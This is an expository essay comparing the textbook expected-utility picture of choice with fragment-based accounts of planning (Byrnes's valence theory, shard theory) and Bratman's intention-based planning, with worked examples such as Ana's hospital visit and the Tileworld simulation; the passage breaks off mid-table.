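# How agents build plans from fragments, and what after-the-fact justification adds

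## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

A choice is deliberate when an agent thinks about what to do before doing it. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act. This usually means a person, though some writers also count organisations and AI systems. Decision theory, the academic study of choice, is mostly about which choices are reasonable for someone with given beliefs and desires. How agents deliberate is a separate and less settled question. On one account, pieces of a plan come to mind, the agent keeps or drops them depending on its competing values, and it acts on the first combination that survives, without ever comparing complete plans. Some people add that the reasons an agent gives for its choice mostly occur to it afterwards.

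### The textbook picture

In the textbook picture, an agent lists its options, scores each one and takes the option with the highest score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the conditions an agent's preferences must meet for such scores to exist. They must be complete, meaning that the agent can rank any two options, either one above the other or as equals. They must also be transitive: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. If the preferences meet both conditions and the set of options is finite, one can always assign the options numbers, called utilities, so that more preferred options get higher numbers.

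These numbers carry only an order. To measure how much better one option is than another, decision theorists bring in lotteries. Suppose you would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If you would be just as happy with Bangkok as with a lottery that gives you a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and otherwise sends you to Amsterdam, then Bangkok scores 0.75. With scores of this kind an agent can also handle uncertainty. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

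EV(A) = Σ U(O) × prob(O | A)

Here A is an action, O ranges over the possible outcomes, U is utility and EV is expected value. The rule is to choose an action with the highest expected value.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon described the person this picture assumes. "Economic man" knows his circumstances impressively well, has stable preferences, and can calculate which available action best satisfies them. Simon thought recent work on business firms had cast serious doubt on this model.

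Economists could already answer that the theory need not describe anyone's thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Paul Samuelson's work on preferences in the 1940s, together with the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shifted economic modellers' attention from reasoning to choice behaviour. If someone's choices are consistent enough, an economist can represent them as maximising expected utility, whatever went on in the person's head. Simon thought this abstraction was what was wrong with the theory. It does no harm for many purposes in economics, but a theory that leaves out the reasoning process can't be right or wrong about that process. The rival to the fragment account is therefore the literal version of the theory, in which the agent really does list the options, score them and pick one.

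### Why an agent cannot list its plans

A person with ten errands to run can put them in 3,628,800 different orders (10 × 9 × 8, and so on down to 1). Considering each order for one second would take 42 days. People plan days like this all the time, and psychologists have watched them do it, so they must be doing something other than checking every order.

A fast computer can check every order of ten errands in moments, but there is still a limit to how many errands it can handle. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock imagined an agent that can take account of just 300 yes-or-no features of its situation. It can distinguish 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, and a plan for the rest of its existence would need an instruction for each one. For comparison, Pollock cites an estimate that the universe contains 10⁷⁸ elementary particles.

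So real agents make smaller plans, which Pollock calls local plans. He then argues that no local plan is best. Suppose an office robot must deliver a document to either of two offices. Office 1 is easier to reach, so delivering there scores higher than delivering to office 2. But the competing plan "deliver to office 2, then recharge the battery" scores higher than delivering to office 1 alone, and "deliver to office 1, then recharge" scores higher than that. An agent can nearly always improve a losing plan by adding something useful, so an agent that waited for a plan with no better competitor would wait forever.

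One obvious objection is that recharging the battery has nothing to do with the delivery, so the robot should compare only plans with the same purpose. Pollock replies with another example. An agent has a one-ton truck and must move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Loading both at once might damage the springs, so two trips are better. But the two-trip plan merges two plans with separate goals, so an agent that may not merge plans would miss it. The example counts against a ban on all merging, but is less effective against someone who fixes the goals and the alternatives in advance, and Pollock allows that a best plan may exist in such "toy problems". *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, had used two proverbs to make a similar distinction. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world there are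 bridges you can't cross until you come to them. Savage held his theory to be valid only in small worlds.

People can still sometimes find the best plan when there is one. Pollock also describes a game with 300 blocks on a table, each with a button that sends a robot arm to remove it. A removed block earns $100 and a push costs $2. Each block has an even chance of being greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only one time in ten. The player gets 300 chances to push, and can pay $1 between them to see which blocks remain. The table has 2⁶⁰⁰ possible states, yet everyone Pollock tried the game on quickly found the optimal plan, which is to push each button once and never pay to look. A first push on a block is worth $53 on average after its cost, a second push on the same block is worth at most $8, and there are just enough chances to push each button once. Since the players found the best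 plan while listing almost nothing, an argument against listing is not enough to rule out optimising.

### Four separate claims

The fragment account puts three claims in place of the textbook picture.

1. An agent builds its plans in pieces. It considers plan fragments, each of them a piece of a possible course of action, such as one step or one subgoal, before it has settled the rest.
2. Several values do the filtering. A value is a lasting influence on decisions that favours some outcomes or actions over others. A filter is any process that removes an option or a fragment from consideration before the final choice.
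3. The agent stops at a workable plan, meaning one that is complete enough to begin and that no active filter has rejected. A better plan may exist.

To these some people add a claim about what agents say:

4. The reasons an agent gives for its choice are mostly reasons it found after choosing.

An agent could logically satisfy any one of these without the others. Route-planning software can build a route road by road while scoring only by travel time and searching until it finds the fastest route. A city council might read every complete bid for a bridge, reject those that fail on safety, cost or noise, and pick the best of the rest. The council filters the bids by several values, but it doesn't assemble a bid from fragments or stop early. Someone selling a house may take the first offer above a fixed price, which is an example of what Simon called satisficing. Each offer arrives whole,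 and price is the only measure. An agent that maximises perfectly could forget its calculations and invent an account of them the next day.

Pollock holds one of these mixed positions, in which agents plan in pieces but apply one measure to the whole. On his theory, agents construct local plans and merge all those they have adopted but not yet carried out into a "master plan". A new local plan is worth adopting if it raises the expected value of the master plan. Evidence that people plan in pieces is therefore consistent with Pollock's theory, and a psychologist would need further evidence to show that people filter plans by several values.

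If an agent acts on the first workable plan it finds, the order in which fragments come to mind can change what it does, even when its values and the facts stay the same. A maximiser with a full list of options chooses the same one whatever order it considers them in, unless several tie for best. The two pictures therefore predict different behaviour here, and an experimenter could look for the difference without asking anyone for their reasons.

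### Cause, reason and justification

"The reason she did it" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action, reasons that motivate the agent and reasons that explain what the agent did. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. Othello's motivating reason is her infidelity, which never happened. His belief that she was unfaithful explains the killing, and no reason favours it.

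In studying choice, it helps to distinguish causes, reasons weighed beforehand, and justifications by when they occur. The cause of a choice is whatever produced it. A reason weighed beforehand is a consideration the agent took into account while still undecided. A justification is a consideration the agent offers after choosing. A single consideration can be all three, and in everyday life people assume that it usually is.

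They can also differ. Someone may weigh two reasons for vacuuming early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, yet act on only one of them. (The philosopher Donald Davidson used this possibility to argue that the reasons people act on must cause what they do, since otherwise nothing would distinguish them from the reasons people have but don't act on.) The encyclopedia entry also gives the example of a corrupt finance minister who taxes sugary drinks to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will also reduce child obesity. If she tells the public that this is why she introduced it, she justifies the tax well but misrepresents her reason for choosing it.

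The minister is lying, but in the harder cases the person is sincere. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) defines rationalisation as the reverse of rational action. A person acting rationally starts from beliefs and desires and works out what to do, whereas a person rationalising has already acted and then constructs the beliefs and desires that would have made the act reasonable. Psychologists also use the word more loosely. *When Rituals Fail* mentions a sense that covers any justification by which people reconcile what they expected with what happened. Cushman's narrower sense is the useful one here because it specifies that the act comes before the reasons constructed for it.

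That claim is easy to misjudge because people nearly always state their reasons after choosing, and a reason stated afterwards may still be one they weighed before. Showing that they did not weigh it requires evidence about what they were thinking before they chose, or evidence that they would have made the same choice without that reason. *Motivated explanation* describes evidence of the second kind in moral judgement. When an interviewer shows people that every explanation they have given is inadequate, they often stand by their verdict. This is only suggestive, because a person might have had a reason they could not put into words.

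On the fragment account, if a filter drops a fragment early, perhaps before the agent has noticed it, the filter is part of the cause of the choice even though the agent never weighed anything. A person who is later asked why she didn't take the bus may have nothing to remember, but she could still produce an answer.

### Four terms from AI research

Much of the recent writing on plan fragments comes from people who work on AI, and they borrow its vocabulary.

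Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training procedure then makes actions that led to high reward more likely in similar situations. Neuroscientists use closely related mathematics to model how animals and people learn.

A world model is an agent's internal representation of how things work. The agent can use it to predict what would follow from an action, and so test a plan fragment in thought before carrying it out.

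A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For these models, the question about reasons and justifications is whether the written reasoning produces the answer.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps. Agents are now usually built around a language model. An agent can run programs, search the web or send messages, and it uses the result of each step to choose the next.

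### Ana's three plans

A small example helps compare the accounts. Ana's friend is in hospital 200 km away. Ana cares about the friendship, money and rest, and she has three candidate plans. In the table, a plus means the plan serves the value and a minus means the plan goes against it.

| Plan | Friendship | Money | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the train and stay in a hotel | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| Drive there and back in a day | +3 | −1 | −1 |
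| Make a video call | +1 | +1 | +1 |

If we start from the table, we already accept much of the textbook picture, because its rows contain complete plans that something must have produced. Ana could have taken the bus, or slept on a cousin's sofa, or sent flowers and gone the following week. If she thinks in fragments, she may start with "take the train", then ask herself where she would sleep, and keep or drop the idea at that point without ever having three finished plans.

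Adding across the columns in each row also assumes a single scale, on which a point of friendship is worth exactly as much as a point of money. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent must be able to compare everything with everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone should have to rank teaching two more people to read against helping two more people reach the age of sixty. Ana might face the same difficulty on a smaller scale, and she might not add at all if any one of her values can rule out a plan.

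## The view that competing values keep or drop pieces of a plan

If Ana thinks in fragments, something in her has to come up with the idea of a train, and something has to determine whether the idea lasts long enough for her to wonder where she would sleep. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has described one way a brain could do both. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who also work on AI safety, have described another, called shard theory. These are the two most developed versions of the fragment account, and both borrow heavily from reinforcement learning.

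### Keeping and discarding thoughts

In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023), Byrnes considers someone who thinks "I could open the window right now". The person may or may not then get up and open it. Byrnes claims that a single brain signal, which he calls valence, determines which happens. The signal acts in a repeating cycle.

1. A part of the brain that Byrnes calls the thought generator produces a thought. The thought can include what the person is seeing, remembering or planning, and which aspects of it they are attending to.
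2. Another part of the brain gives the thought a valence, which can be positive or negative.
3. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and grows stronger. If the thought includes an immediate plan to move, the person will probably move.
4. If the valence is negative, the thought disappears and the thought generator supplies a different one, partly at random.

Byrnes compares this to a swimming bacterium, which keeps going while its direction is good and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. He guesses that the human signal descends from a similar one in worm-like ancestors 600 million years ago.

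Some valence is innate. For example, pain makes valence negative, and eating when hungry makes it positive. The rest is learned from experience, so a hungry person can find the idea of walking to a sweet shop attractive before tasting anything. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's larger theory, which divides the brain into a subsystem that learns during the animal's lifetime and a mostly hardwired one that sets its goals and rewards.

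The cycle doesn't require a person to list every plan, because she only has to react to the thought she is having now. It can also build a plan out of parts. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes imagines eating a sandwich for dinner and likes the idea. This isn't yet a plan, because it doesn't include any action. He then thinks of walking to a place called Saul's to eat one. The new thought contains the old one, so it is probably attractive too, and it is concrete enough to act on. He goes without comparing Saul's with anywhere else.

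Byrnes thinks that when a person likes one part of a thought and dislikes another, the brain tries to replace the bad part and keep the good one. It can only do this to a limited extent, because the parts of a thought constrain each other. Byrnes mentions this mechanism as one of many details his simplified picture leaves out, but the fragment account depends on it. Without it, an agent that disliked one step of a plan would have to throw away the whole plan and start again.

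### Why an action has no valence of its own

On this account, valence belongs to a thought, and the same action can appear in many thoughts. Byrnes gives the example of someone with mixed feelings about going to the gym, who finds the thought "I will go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" attractive but not the thought "I will go to the loud, cold, smelly gym." Both thoughts involve the same action, so going to the gym has no valence of its own.

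Byrnes offers a rough formula for this in his second post on valence. Thoughts are made of pieces, each piece has a valence, and the valence of the thought is something like a weighted average:

V(thought) ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v₁ to vₙ are the valences of the pieces, and each weight w depends on how much the person attends to that piece. Suppose that keeping the resolution is worth +4 and the noise and smell are worth −3. Someone who gives the resolution 80% of their attention gets 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = +2.6, and goes. If the percentages are reversed, the result is −1.6, and they stay at home.

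The formula also explains why an unpleasant step can stay in an attractive plan. Byrnes describes someone who is cold and dislikes climbing the stairs but has to go up to get a sweater. While climbing, the person thinks "I'm getting a sweater", and that thought includes the expected warmth. If the stairs are worth −1 and the warmth +3, an even split of attention gives +1. A person who could think only about the stairs wouldn't climb them.

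Valence is different from pleasure. Someone solving an equation may consider subtracting 3 from both sides, see that it won't help, and drop the idea. Byrnes says the idea had negative valence even though it wasn't unpleasant.

In Byrnes's view, every thought brings a quick judgement with it, and thinking carefully means having more thoughts and so more of these judgements. He also holds that every thought ends up with one number, its valence, whatever mixture of hunger, friendship and pride went into it. Valence is then a common currency, a single scale on which an agent is supposed to compare all its options. The fragment account does not need this assumption, since several values could also act on a fragment separately.

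### When the same signal acts on beliefs

An agent that drops unattractive plans might also drop unwelcome facts. In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes argues that the brain has a good defence against this, because it learns its world model by predicting what it will sense next and correcting the model when the prediction fails. Someone who opens an empty wallet learns that it is empty, however much they wanted cash.

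The defence is incomplete, because people choose what evidence to look at. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He can't simply decide to believe it, but he can search for news about violent socialists, read the top fifty stories and avoid thinking about what he is doing. His world model then learns from those stories in the normal way, and he ends up with a sincere belief.

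The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever someone looks for a plan. In Byrnes's example of working out how to open a coconut, he holds on to the end of the plan, "and then the coconut will be open", while he searches for a beginning that would lead there. He wants the coconut open, so every thought in the search gets some positive valence from its ending, and he keeps going. If he instead tries to think of ways a widget he designed might fail, every thought ends with "and then the widget will fail", which would be embarrassing and mean more work, so he is likely to stop early or not start. According to Byrnes, this is why organisations often give the job of finding flaws to a separate "red team", whose members want the plan to fail.

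So valence affects which fragments an agent looks for, as well as which it keeps. An agent could keep a seriously flawed plan without ever weighing the flaw, because the thought of looking for flaws was itself unattractive. Such motivated reasoning should be weakest where mistakes have quick consequences for the person making them. Byrnes points out that most people don't deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, since they would get wet. He thinks people can reduce motivated reasoning by making it less painful to be wrong and by taking pride in looking for flaws.

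### How shards form and bid

Pope and Turner start with how someone comes to value anything, whereas Byrnes starts with a signal and asks what it does to thoughts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, which then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Similar thoughts become more likely in similar situations. The theory calls the result a friendship shard, where a shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts.

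Pope and Turner use a baby who likes juice to explain how shards could come to influence plans. At first the baby has only a reflex to grab and drink any juice in front of it. One day the juice is behind the baby, who happens to turn round, sees it and drinks. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab. After this happens enough times, the baby turns round when it believes juice is behind it. Later still, the baby moves its arm if it predicts that doing so will bring the juice into view.

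By then the baby has other shards too. A baby that turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice, gets neither, and learning should discourage this switching. Some process must settle on one plan, and Pope and Turner call it bidding. The juice shard bids for a plan when its activity makes the baby more likely to carry out that plan, because similar activity led to juice in the past.

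Something like bidding may occur in simpler animals. The neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet describes how the lamprey, an eel-like fish, chooses between behaviours such as tracking prey and fleeing a predator. Each behaviour has its own small brain region, which sends a stronger signal the more valuable the behaviour would be at that moment. A group of structures called the basal ganglia keeps all the behaviours switched off by default. One of these structures, the striatum, receives the signals and selects the strongest, and the basal ganglia then let that behaviour go ahead. This model is useful for choices between whole behaviours that exclude each other, as fleeing and tracking prey do, but less useful for planning, where one plan can often serve several values at once, as it would if Ana found a cheap way to make the visit.

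Turner's example of a mature shard is valuing candy. He imagines it as a few thousand small rules, which tens of thousands of rewards have built up over a lifetime. He makes up three of them:

- If there is candy in the centre of the person's vision, they grab it.
- If their hunger is above 50, their sugar level is below 6, and the plan they have begun to form would make candy obtainable, they make getting candy a subgoal.
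- If they hear the word "candy" and their hunger is above 20, they salivate.

The second rule is a simple example of the fragment account, since it responds to the beginning of a plan by adding a piece. No single rule is essential to the value. Without the rule about salivating, the person would still value candy, just as two pupils can both care about school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other about learning.

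Turner concludes that it is a "type error" to talk of maximising a value in this sense, because a collection of rules need not produce any number to maximise. (Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI safety, thinks people can work out what their shards are for and then pursue that directly.)

Shards can also influence one another through the plans an agent makes. Turner describes a man who is kind to his wife except in one particular holiday home, where he becomes abusive. His kinder values are active everywhere else, and if he knows about the problem, they can lead him to reject any plan that includes going to the house, so the harmful influence is never activated.

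On any version of the fragment account, a competing value can only remove what the agent has in some way represented. A commenter on Turner's work gave the example of someone who is afraid of spiders and agrees to sleep in a haunted house to win a bet. He never pictures the night in any detail, so he never thinks of spiders and his fear doesn't affect his decision.

### A planner with one shard

Turner has also sketched a planner in code for an imaginary agent that values diamonds. The version below corrects two mistakes and uses simpler names. The function `predict` is the agent's world model, and `diamond_shard` scores a predicted future.

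```
 1  plan = do_nothing
 2  score = diamond_shard(predict(plan))
 3  repeat:
 4      improved = false
 5      for each change in suggest_changes(plan, 5):
 6          new_plan = modify(plan, change)
 7          new_score = diamond_shard(predict(new_plan))
 8          if new_score > score:
 9              plan = new_plan
10              score = new_score
11              improved = true
12              leave the for-loop
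13      if not improved:
14          if execute(plan) finishes the job: stop
```

The agent starts with a plan to do nothing (line 1), predicts what would happen and scores the result (line 2). It then enters a loop (line 3), starting each round by noting that it hasn't yet found an improvement (line 4). The world model generates five changes to the current plan, and the agent tries them one at a time (line 5). For each change, it modifies a copy of the plan (line 6), then predicts and scores the consequences (line 7). If the new score is higher (line 8), the agent adopts the new plan and its score (lines 9 and 10), records the improvement (line 11) and goes back for five new changes (line 12). If none of the five helps (line 13), it carries out its current plan, then starts another round if there is more to do (line 14).

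Line 7 of Turner's original code predicts the consequences of the old plan instead of the new one. The score therefore never rises, so the agent rejects every change and keeps its plan to do nothing. The code also keeps working through the same five suggestions after one has succeeded, and it carries out the plan after every batch, even when that batch improved the plan. Turner's comments in the code make clear that he wanted the agent to get new suggestions after each improvement and to act only when it could find no more improvements.

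With these corrections, the planner matches the fragment account in building its plan one change at a time and in acting on a plan that may not be the best. But it has trouble with steps that are useful only in combination. Suppose there are diamonds under a field and the agent needs both a map and a shovel to get them. Adding just the map or just the shovel to the plan produces no diamonds, so the score stays the same and the agent drops the idea. The agent succeeds only if a single suggestion happens to include both. Byrnes's coconut search handles this better, because someone who already has "and then I dig up the diamonds" in mind will find the idea of a map attractive because of where it leads.

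The code also fits poorly with Turner's remark about type errors, because `diamond_shard` returns the sort of number that he says a shard need not have. He could reply that the agent uses the number only to compare a few neighbouring plans, and never searches for the highest possible score. That does differ from the textbook picture, but the code still doesn't show how an agent could plan with values that produce no scores.

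A more serious limitation is that the code has only one shard, so it leaves out the competition between values. Suppose we add a second shard, for safety, and a change raises the diamond score by 3 but lowers the safety score by 1. Line 8 no longer determines whether the agent accepts the change. The agent would accept it if it added the scores, but reject it if either shard could block a change.

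Turner has conceded much of this. One critic asked what happens between simple reflexes and shards that negotiate like little agents, and whether the theory had only moved the original problem inside the head. Turner replied that the gap was smaller than the critic thought but still substantial, and that it included the question of how values negotiate. He added that shards are probably not best thought of as rational agents, and that he was confused about how they resemble them. He later said that he had got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material, and that he had not confirmed some of his basic suspicions by experiment. So shard theory has a plausible account of where values come from and how a value could respond to a half-formed plan, but it doesn't yet explain how several values together settle on a complete one.

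### Ana's plan, fragment by fragment

We can make up for this with Byrnes's rule that a thought survives if its total is positive. For simplicity, we assume Ana attends to everything equally, so we can just add up her scores. The train and hotel together scored +5 for friendship, −3 for money and +2 for rest. Suppose the train contributes +5, −1 and +1, for a total of +5, and the hotel contributes 0, −2 and +1, for a total of −1. The day trip by car totals +1 and the video call +3. Ana acts as soon as she has a plan complete enough to begin.

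| Ideas, in the order they arise | Running total | What Ana does |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the train", then "stay in a hotel" | +5, then +4 | Keeps both ideas and goes by train |
| "Make a video call" | +3 | Calls her friend |
| "Pay for a hotel", then "drive there and back in a day" | −1, then +1 | Drops the hotel and drives |

Ana has the same values and information in every row, yet she does three different things. An agent that compared the finished plans by their totals would take the train every time. For Ana, the hotel is worth its price when she has already thought of the train, just as the stairs are worth climbing to get the sweater, but it is only an expense when she thinks of it first.

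These order effects would be weaker if Ana kept thinking. In the first row, she might notice that the hotel is the bad part of the plan, keep the train and look for somewhere else to sleep. If she remembers her cousin's sofa, which is free but gives her no extra rest, the total rises to +5. In Turner's planner, an agent that considered fifty changes at a time would likewise depend less on luck than one that considered five. The fragment account therefore predicts that the order of ideas will matter most when people are in a hurry or stop at the first acceptable plan.

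According to shard theory, Ana's scores could change as she plans. If her concern about money becomes active only when she sees a price, she might choose the train and the hotel, then drop the whole plan when she opens the booking page.

### What would count against it

Byrnes writes that "we do things exactly when they're positive-valence" should feel almost tautological. In his introduction to valence, he asks readers to think of something they did even though the thought of doing it felt purely negative. He says that anyone who finds an example is using "valence" differently from him, because there must have been some motive, even if it was only morbid curiosity or a wish to get the thing over with. With this definition, nobody's behaviour can count against the claim. If a woman hates the dentist but goes anyway, she must have had a positive thought about going, and our only evidence for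 that thought is that she went.

It is fine for a claim to be true by definition, but such a claim can't be evidence for the theory. The part of the theory that could be false is its claim about the brain. Byrnes says that valence is a real signal carried by neurons, and that many systems contribute to it before it acts on thoughts. He accepts that someone could deny that this signal exists. They would be right if neuroscientists found several separate systems that could each stop a thought or start an action without working through a shared signal. Byrnes presents the details of his theory as his current beliefs, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

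Byrnes also proposes consequences that go beyond the definition of valence. If something lowered the valence of every thought, he expects the person would have symptoms much like those of depression. Raising the valence of every thought should produce something like mania, and pushing every thought to one extreme or the other should produce something like narcissistic personality disorder. A researcher testing these ideas would need a way to measure valence that didn't depend on what the patient did next.

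Byrnes admits that worry is a counterexample to his claim that an attractive ending keeps a search going. A father whose teenage daughter is late home imagines that she has been injured, then arrested, then murdered. He hates these thoughts, but they keep coming. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention. When your arm itches badly, nearly every thought you can have is about the itch, so discarding one only makes room for another. He thinks anxiety restricts thoughts in the same way.

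This may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test. Byrnes defines attention as voluntary when the brain system that uses valence controls it, so he could explain any unwelcome thought that persisted by calling the attention involuntary. For itches, he suggests that the signal goes from the nerves to the brainstem and acts directly on attention. The explanation would be a good one if researchers could find a similar route for worry and detect it without first checking whether the thought had persisted.

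The formula for adding up pieces has a similar weakness. Someone who dislikes rain will like the thought "the rain is about to stop", although rain is one of its pieces. Byrnes discusses such examples and replies that concepts can be more complex than they look, so "the end of the rain" would be a concept with its own valence. But one could explain away any exception to the formula by adding another concept. Byrnes says he doesn't know the details and would not publish them if he did, because they would do more to help people build artificial general intelligence than to make it safe. Without those details, the formula helps illustrate the account but predicts little.

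Order effects are easier to test because the tests don't require brain measurements. If people with little time and no full list of options in front of them still made the same choice regardless of what came to mind first, that would count against both versions of the fragment account.

### Plans that people take from others

Another objection is that people mostly don't construct plans. One of Byrnes's examples of foresight is ordering *prinsesstårta*, a Swedish cake, well before he will eat it. A critic who also loves cake replied that ordering food a week ahead had never occurred to them, because they had never picked up the habit from anyone. The critic doubts that the brain could learn such a plan from rewards, since the cake arrives a week after the order and the brain would have to work out which of the week's actions led to it. A simpler explanation is that people copy the plan from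 each other. For example, pupils about to leave school start looking at universities because that is what people do at that age, and few have worked back from their long-term goals.

This directly challenges the story about the baby and the juice, in which general planning grows out of simple movements. The critic thinks the seemingly general ability to plan is a collection of separate habits. In this view, cultures have kept the habits that worked, and people learn them by imitation and to gain approval. In 2026 the critic added that language models now break complicated programming tasks into parts and generate new options to try. The critic argued that they do this by imitating human patterns of planning, and that further training reinforces the right ones.

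People can learn some things without copying anyone. One reader said that a person locked in a room with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire would get better at the game. The critic agreed, and said that the argument applies where feedback is slow. Another reader described planning a move to Britain. He chose a visa, worked back from it to when he needed to graduate, and estimated his chances from other applicants' reports. The critic answered that this reader had only bothered to learn about such things because he wanted to be the sort of person who knows how to get things done. That may explain why he had the pieces of the plan, but he still had to fit them to his own dates, and nobody could have given him the finished plan.

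Byrnes can also reply that imitation itself works through valence. If the popular children at school take up skateboarding, another child starts to find the idea attractive and then acts on it. This would explain why people copy some plans and not others. It doesn't defend the claim that they build plans from fragments, since the child may copy the whole activity at once. How much of the fragment account holds depends on how often people assemble plans from borrowed parts rather than adopt them whole. The critic accepts that people do some assembling. For example, someone can picture a dream job, be drawn to it, and fill in the steps that lead there.

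### Staying with one problem

Filling in those steps takes time, and it is not obvious why an agent of this kind would keep at it. If the brain replaces unattractive thoughts until it finds an attractive one, someone planning how to get a cake could drift into imagining a warm blanket, which is just as pleasant and needs no planning. Byrnes can say that the idea of the cake stays active and makes thoughts about how to get it more appealing. But this helps only while the idea stays active, and the blanket may appeal more. He could also accept the conclusion, since people do daydream and put things off. But they also finish degrees, build houses, and return in the morning to a problem they left the night before. Ana may have to think about the hospital visit on and off for days, even though many other thoughts are more pleasant than train timetables. A signal that responds only to her present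 thought does not commit her to coming back to the visit.

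## The view that existing intentions filter new options

Ana is more likely to return to the train timetables if she has already decided to go. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman develops a theory of planning in which an intention like hers is a commitment to act that belongs to a partial plan and limits which further options the agent considers.

Suppose Ana decides on Monday to take the train on Saturday. She hasn't chosen a train or a place to sleep, but her decision already affects her thinking. She now has to work out where to stay. The decision also rules out options that conflict with it, such as an extra shift on Saturday. She can assume in her other planning that she will be away, so she asks a neighbour to feed the cat. She doesn't have to reconsider every morning how best to spend her weekend.

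A plan can only help in this way if Ana mostly sticks to it. It must also be consistent with her beliefs and her other plans, and she must fill in the missing steps by the time she needs them. She can leave the choice of hotel open on Monday, but not on Saturday night. Leaving steps open also helps, because a vague plan conflicts with fewer other plans. Someone who plans to spend all their cash at lunch can't also plan to buy a book with cash, but they can plan to buy the book and decide later how to pay.

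### The components of a planning agent

Bratman, Israel and Pollack, in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), turned this theory into a design for an AI agent. The world changes while an agent thinks, and they wanted to keep the agent from thinking for so long that its conclusions might be out of date. The agent stores its beliefs, desires and intentions, along with a library of recipes for achieving things, and five components use this information.

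1. The means-end reasoner takes an unfinished plan and proposes ways to complete it. If the agent intends to read a certain book, it might propose going to the library or going to the bookshop.
2. The opportunity analyser proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. These options need not serve anything the agent already intends.
3. The compatibility filter compares each proposed option with the agent's existing plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation.
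4. The filter override works alongside the compatibility filter and looks for conditions that the designer has specified. If an incompatible option meets one of them, it goes to deliberation anyway, together with the intention it conflicts with.
5. Deliberation weighs the options it receives and produces new intentions, which the agent adds to its plans.

The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or the agent would save nothing by having it. One simple test is whether an option overlaps in time with something the agent already intends to do. Simple tests are sometimes wrong, and Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" if it lets some incompatible options through and "clogged" if it blocks some compatible ones. A filter that blocked everything else on Ana's Saturday would be clogged, because she could phone her sister from the train.

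Like the agent in the fragment account, this agent builds its plans piece by piece, and it can start to act before a plan is complete. But its filter tests only whether an option is consistent with the agent's plans, not whether the option is attractive. If both the library and the bookshop pass the filter, the agent compares them instead of taking the first one that passed.

### When ignoring an option pays

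Bratman and colleagues illustrate the design with a robot called Rosie that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a terminal by replacing its picture tube, and brings a new tube. On arrival it finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind. Using the spare would conflict with Rosie's intention to use the tube it brought, so the filter rejects that option.

Suppose the spare is in fact better and would save 10 minutes of repairs later, but the filter leads Rosie to fit the worse tube without comparing the two. If the comparison would take 25 minutes, the filter saves Rosie 15 minutes overall. If it would take 2 minutes, Rosie loses 8 minutes, and fitting the worse tube is a mistake only in this case.

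The override can also help or do harm. If Rosie finds that someone has just turned the contrast down, it should certainly reconsider, since turning a knob is much cheaper than replacing a tube. If it instead finds that the old tube can be repaired, it may spend a long time comparing repair with replacement, only to learn that repair is slightly better. It would have done more good by replacing the tube and going to its next job.

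Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders because of an incompatible option, and bold when it ignores one. No override can make an agent cautious only when caution is worthwhile. It would have to identify in advance the cases where deliberation would change the plan for the better, and the agent could then make the change without deliberating. A designer can only look for an override that does well on average. Bratman applies a similar standard to people in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*. They often stick to a plan out of habit, without considering whether to reconsider it, and he thinks this can be rational if the habit is a good one to have.

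### Tests in a simulated world

In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) tested a version of this design in a simulation. An agent moves around a grid of obstacles, tiles and holes, and scores points by pushing tiles into a hole until the hole is full. New holes appear as it works, so it must often choose between continuing with its current hole and switching to another.

In one version of the agent, deliberation estimates the value of a hole *h* that needs *n* tiles with this formula:

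LV(h) = score(h) / [dist(a, h) + 2·dist(h, t₁) + … + 2·dist(h, tₙ)]

LV stands for "likely value", *a* is the agent, and t₁ to tₙ are the tiles. The formula divides the points by a rough measure of the walking involved. The distance to each tile counts twice, roughly because the agent has to go out to the tile and push it back. The override is simpler, and sends a new hole to deliberation if it is worth at least a certain number of points more than the current one:

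score(new hole) − score(current hole) > v

The designer chooses v. A high v makes the agent bold, and a sufficiently negative v makes it consider every new option. The table below lists three invented holes, each needing two tiles. The agent is on its way to hole A when B and C appear.

| Hole | Score | Steps from agent | Steps from hole to tiles | Likely value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 12/12 = 1 |
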